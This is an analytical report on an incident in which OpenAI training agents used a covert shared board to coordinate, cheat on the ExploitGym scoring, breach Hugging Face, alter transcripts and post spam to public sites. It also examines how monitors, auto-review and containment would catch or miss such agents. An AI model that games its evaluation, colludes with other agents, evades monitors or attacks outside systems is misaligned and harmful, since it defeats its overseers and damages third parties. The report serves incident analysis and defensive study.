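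Better detectors would therefore have closed one of the gaps in the table, but the others needed people to connect what they had seen and act on it. OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, states that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of models adopting misaligned strategies for hard tasks. A security team that finds a vulnerability in a service will fix it, but may not ask why the agents were looking for one or whether they will look for another.

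OpenAI now plans a single procedure for both kinds of problem. It will define which behaviours staff must report, who must take part and who may stop a run. The draft list of triggers includes unauthorised coordination between agents, alongside the new paging rules for severe alerts.

### A steady count that hid a change

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during one of the training runs behind the main model and measured how often the agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed roughly flat as training went on, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

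OpenAI published the trend as charts without a table of values, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a defender reviews 10,000 sessions each week.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any unauthorised message | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, sessions that share forbidden data | 2 | 30 |

If the weekly total normally varies with a standard deviation of 10, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average has a threshold of 130, which the total never reaches. Serious cases alone average 2 a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an alarm set the same way for them has a threshold of about 6 and would sound long before the weekly count reached 30.

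A baseline should count serious cases separately, because a rise in a small category is easily lost in the ordinary variation of the total. OpenAI plotted serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of all cases. The average severity of messages would also have risen, but that average depends on how many points the defender gives to each kind of message.

Separate counts require someone to decide beforehand what is serious, whereas OpenAI decided in hindsight. In May, a note asking for a missing file might well have been classed as harmless, although it started the board. A cautious defender would also have an alarm for the first case of any new kind of contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated, however mild.

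Baselines are also harder to use during training because the model keeps changing. A rolling baseline would adapt to the model's growing misconduct, so the defender has to compare new sessions with a fixed baseline from the start of the run.

In the same review, OpenAI found that other measures did change. Agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and cheating rose over the training runs behind the incident. In the ExploitGym tests, agents were more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. These findings come only from OpenAI's review of its own runs, and the company gives no error rates for the models that classified the sessions.

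### Would OpenAI's current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning and actions would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to come before about 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for two days and the main board had been running for more than 29 hours. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and one called the board a "covert mailbox among agents". A model reading such text would plausibly have raised an alarm in time.

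OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms would have come with it. This matters most at the beginning, when few agents are misbehaving. Suppose the test had 30,000 agents, and the monitor caught 90% of the agents on the board and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. With 53 agents on the board, as on the first night, it would raise about 48 true alarms and 299 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be true. With 1,200 agents on the board, 79% would be true, but by then the attack would have been under way. A false positive rate of 1% may also be optimistic for a hacking test.

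The claim also covers only the July incident. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor would have flagged the note of 12 May, which would be a harder and more useful test. Since OpenAI revised the monitor after studying the July incident, its success there is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

Live use provides better evidence. In the September case described earlier, the monitors caught, within 15 minutes, a model that had reached the internet, and they did so without advance instructions on what to look for. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, and the monitors didn't prevent the model from getting out.

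The second claim is about auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, the share of actions flagged or the false positive rate.

This is a strong result for raising an alarm, because one flag in a session is enough to alert someone, but it is weaker for blocking. If auto-review stopped 90% of dangerous actions and an agent made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On a shared board, one agent's success can help hundreds of others. A replay also can't show what these very persistent agents would have tried after a refusal.

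OpenAI also says that its public products' filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But the test consists of such work, so the filters would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing as they were told. In another preliminary experiment, using the instructions and software from the coding product cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems by more than 99%. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, up to seven would remain. Even one could be enough, since a single agent found and posted the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face.

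No outsider has confirmed these claims. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### How agents took up one another's goals

Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. These agents all needed another way to get a passing score.

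Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They didn't submit the answers, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. Instead, the agents spent the following days trying to disguise how they had got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the check.

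Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An analysis model labelled the reasons each agent gave in its reasoning, and an agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
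| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve a goal they already had, and only a quarter cited an order. A detector of injected instructions would probably have found little in their messages, because no outsider had planted any. The reproduction number is also a poor measure here, because every agent that finds a shared board can read every message on it.

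Still, agents took on work for one another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others information. One tried to postpone such an experiment, was pressed to keep its promise, and appears to have gone ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

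Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. The agent that proposed the plan then dropped it.

The researchers found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of those wrote that they had no way to. OWASP recommends watchdog agents that check their peers, and this case suggests that watchdogs should be separate from the work, gain no score from it, and be able to contact a person directly. Ordinary agents would also benefit from a way to report an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

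### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the board, many of which were fragments of files. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the period. They could not run the main model themselves.

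No one could read so much text in six days, so the researchers relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers caught a number of errors and expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, which made this an especially awkward case of a monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but cannot rule them out.

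The records are slightly in doubt because the researchers found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts in small tests. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors finally used.

OpenAI set the dates of access, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them.

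For a defender, the investigation's most serious limit is the dates and questions it covered. It left out the May events, the alert of 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response, so the account of who saw each signal and what they did relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

Critics have found that account incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that it contains essentially none of the models' own reasoning and none from OpenAI's staff. Without the staff's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell why those on call let the June run continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap, reporting that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness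 and warned that any other approach would fail.

### Closing the routes

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It initially cut off all outbound network access from the research sandboxes and later removed the package service from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model.

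The longer-term changes treat any single part of the system as something an agent might take over:

- **Outbound connections:** research systems may contact only a short list of approved destinations.
- **Indirect routes:** high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, which follows the argument for containing every path a system could use. They may use only a cached copy of web content, and only where a particular job needs it.
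- **Network boundaries:** separate gateways and firewalls enforce the limits, so that a compromised workload cannot change its own.
- **Sandboxes:** risky code runs in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster.
- **Shared services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that could offer a way around these limits.

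OpenAI is also adding traps that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, regular automated attacks on its own defences, and a tool for halting every test of a given type at once, which would have been useful on 19 July.

These measures deal more thoroughly with routes to the internet than with routes between agents. The main board was in a cache, and high-risk workloads may still use a cache of web content. If many agents share that cache, they may find a way to leave traces there for one another. OpenAI doesn't say whether each agent will have its own copy. It could test for such a channel by putting two agents in separate sandboxes and checking whether one can detect anything the other does.

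Isolation also makes more work for OpenAI's staff, who now have to install packages in advance or request exceptions. OpenAI had provided packages and web access because some research needed them.

### What later reviews found

OpenAI's agents also left messages outside the package service. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organisations about activity by its models during training and testing. In some cases agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, and in others they had posted material on public websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* gives the example of agents using public wiki pages as shared message boards. Newspapers reported that the affected organisations included the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities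 and Exchange Commission.

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services before the new safeguards were in place. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it had identified, and was still reviewing past activity.

To prevent agents that need the web from using public websites as message boards, an operator can let them read pages but not submit anything. For agents whose job includes submitting forms or editing pages, the operator would have to approve sites one by one.
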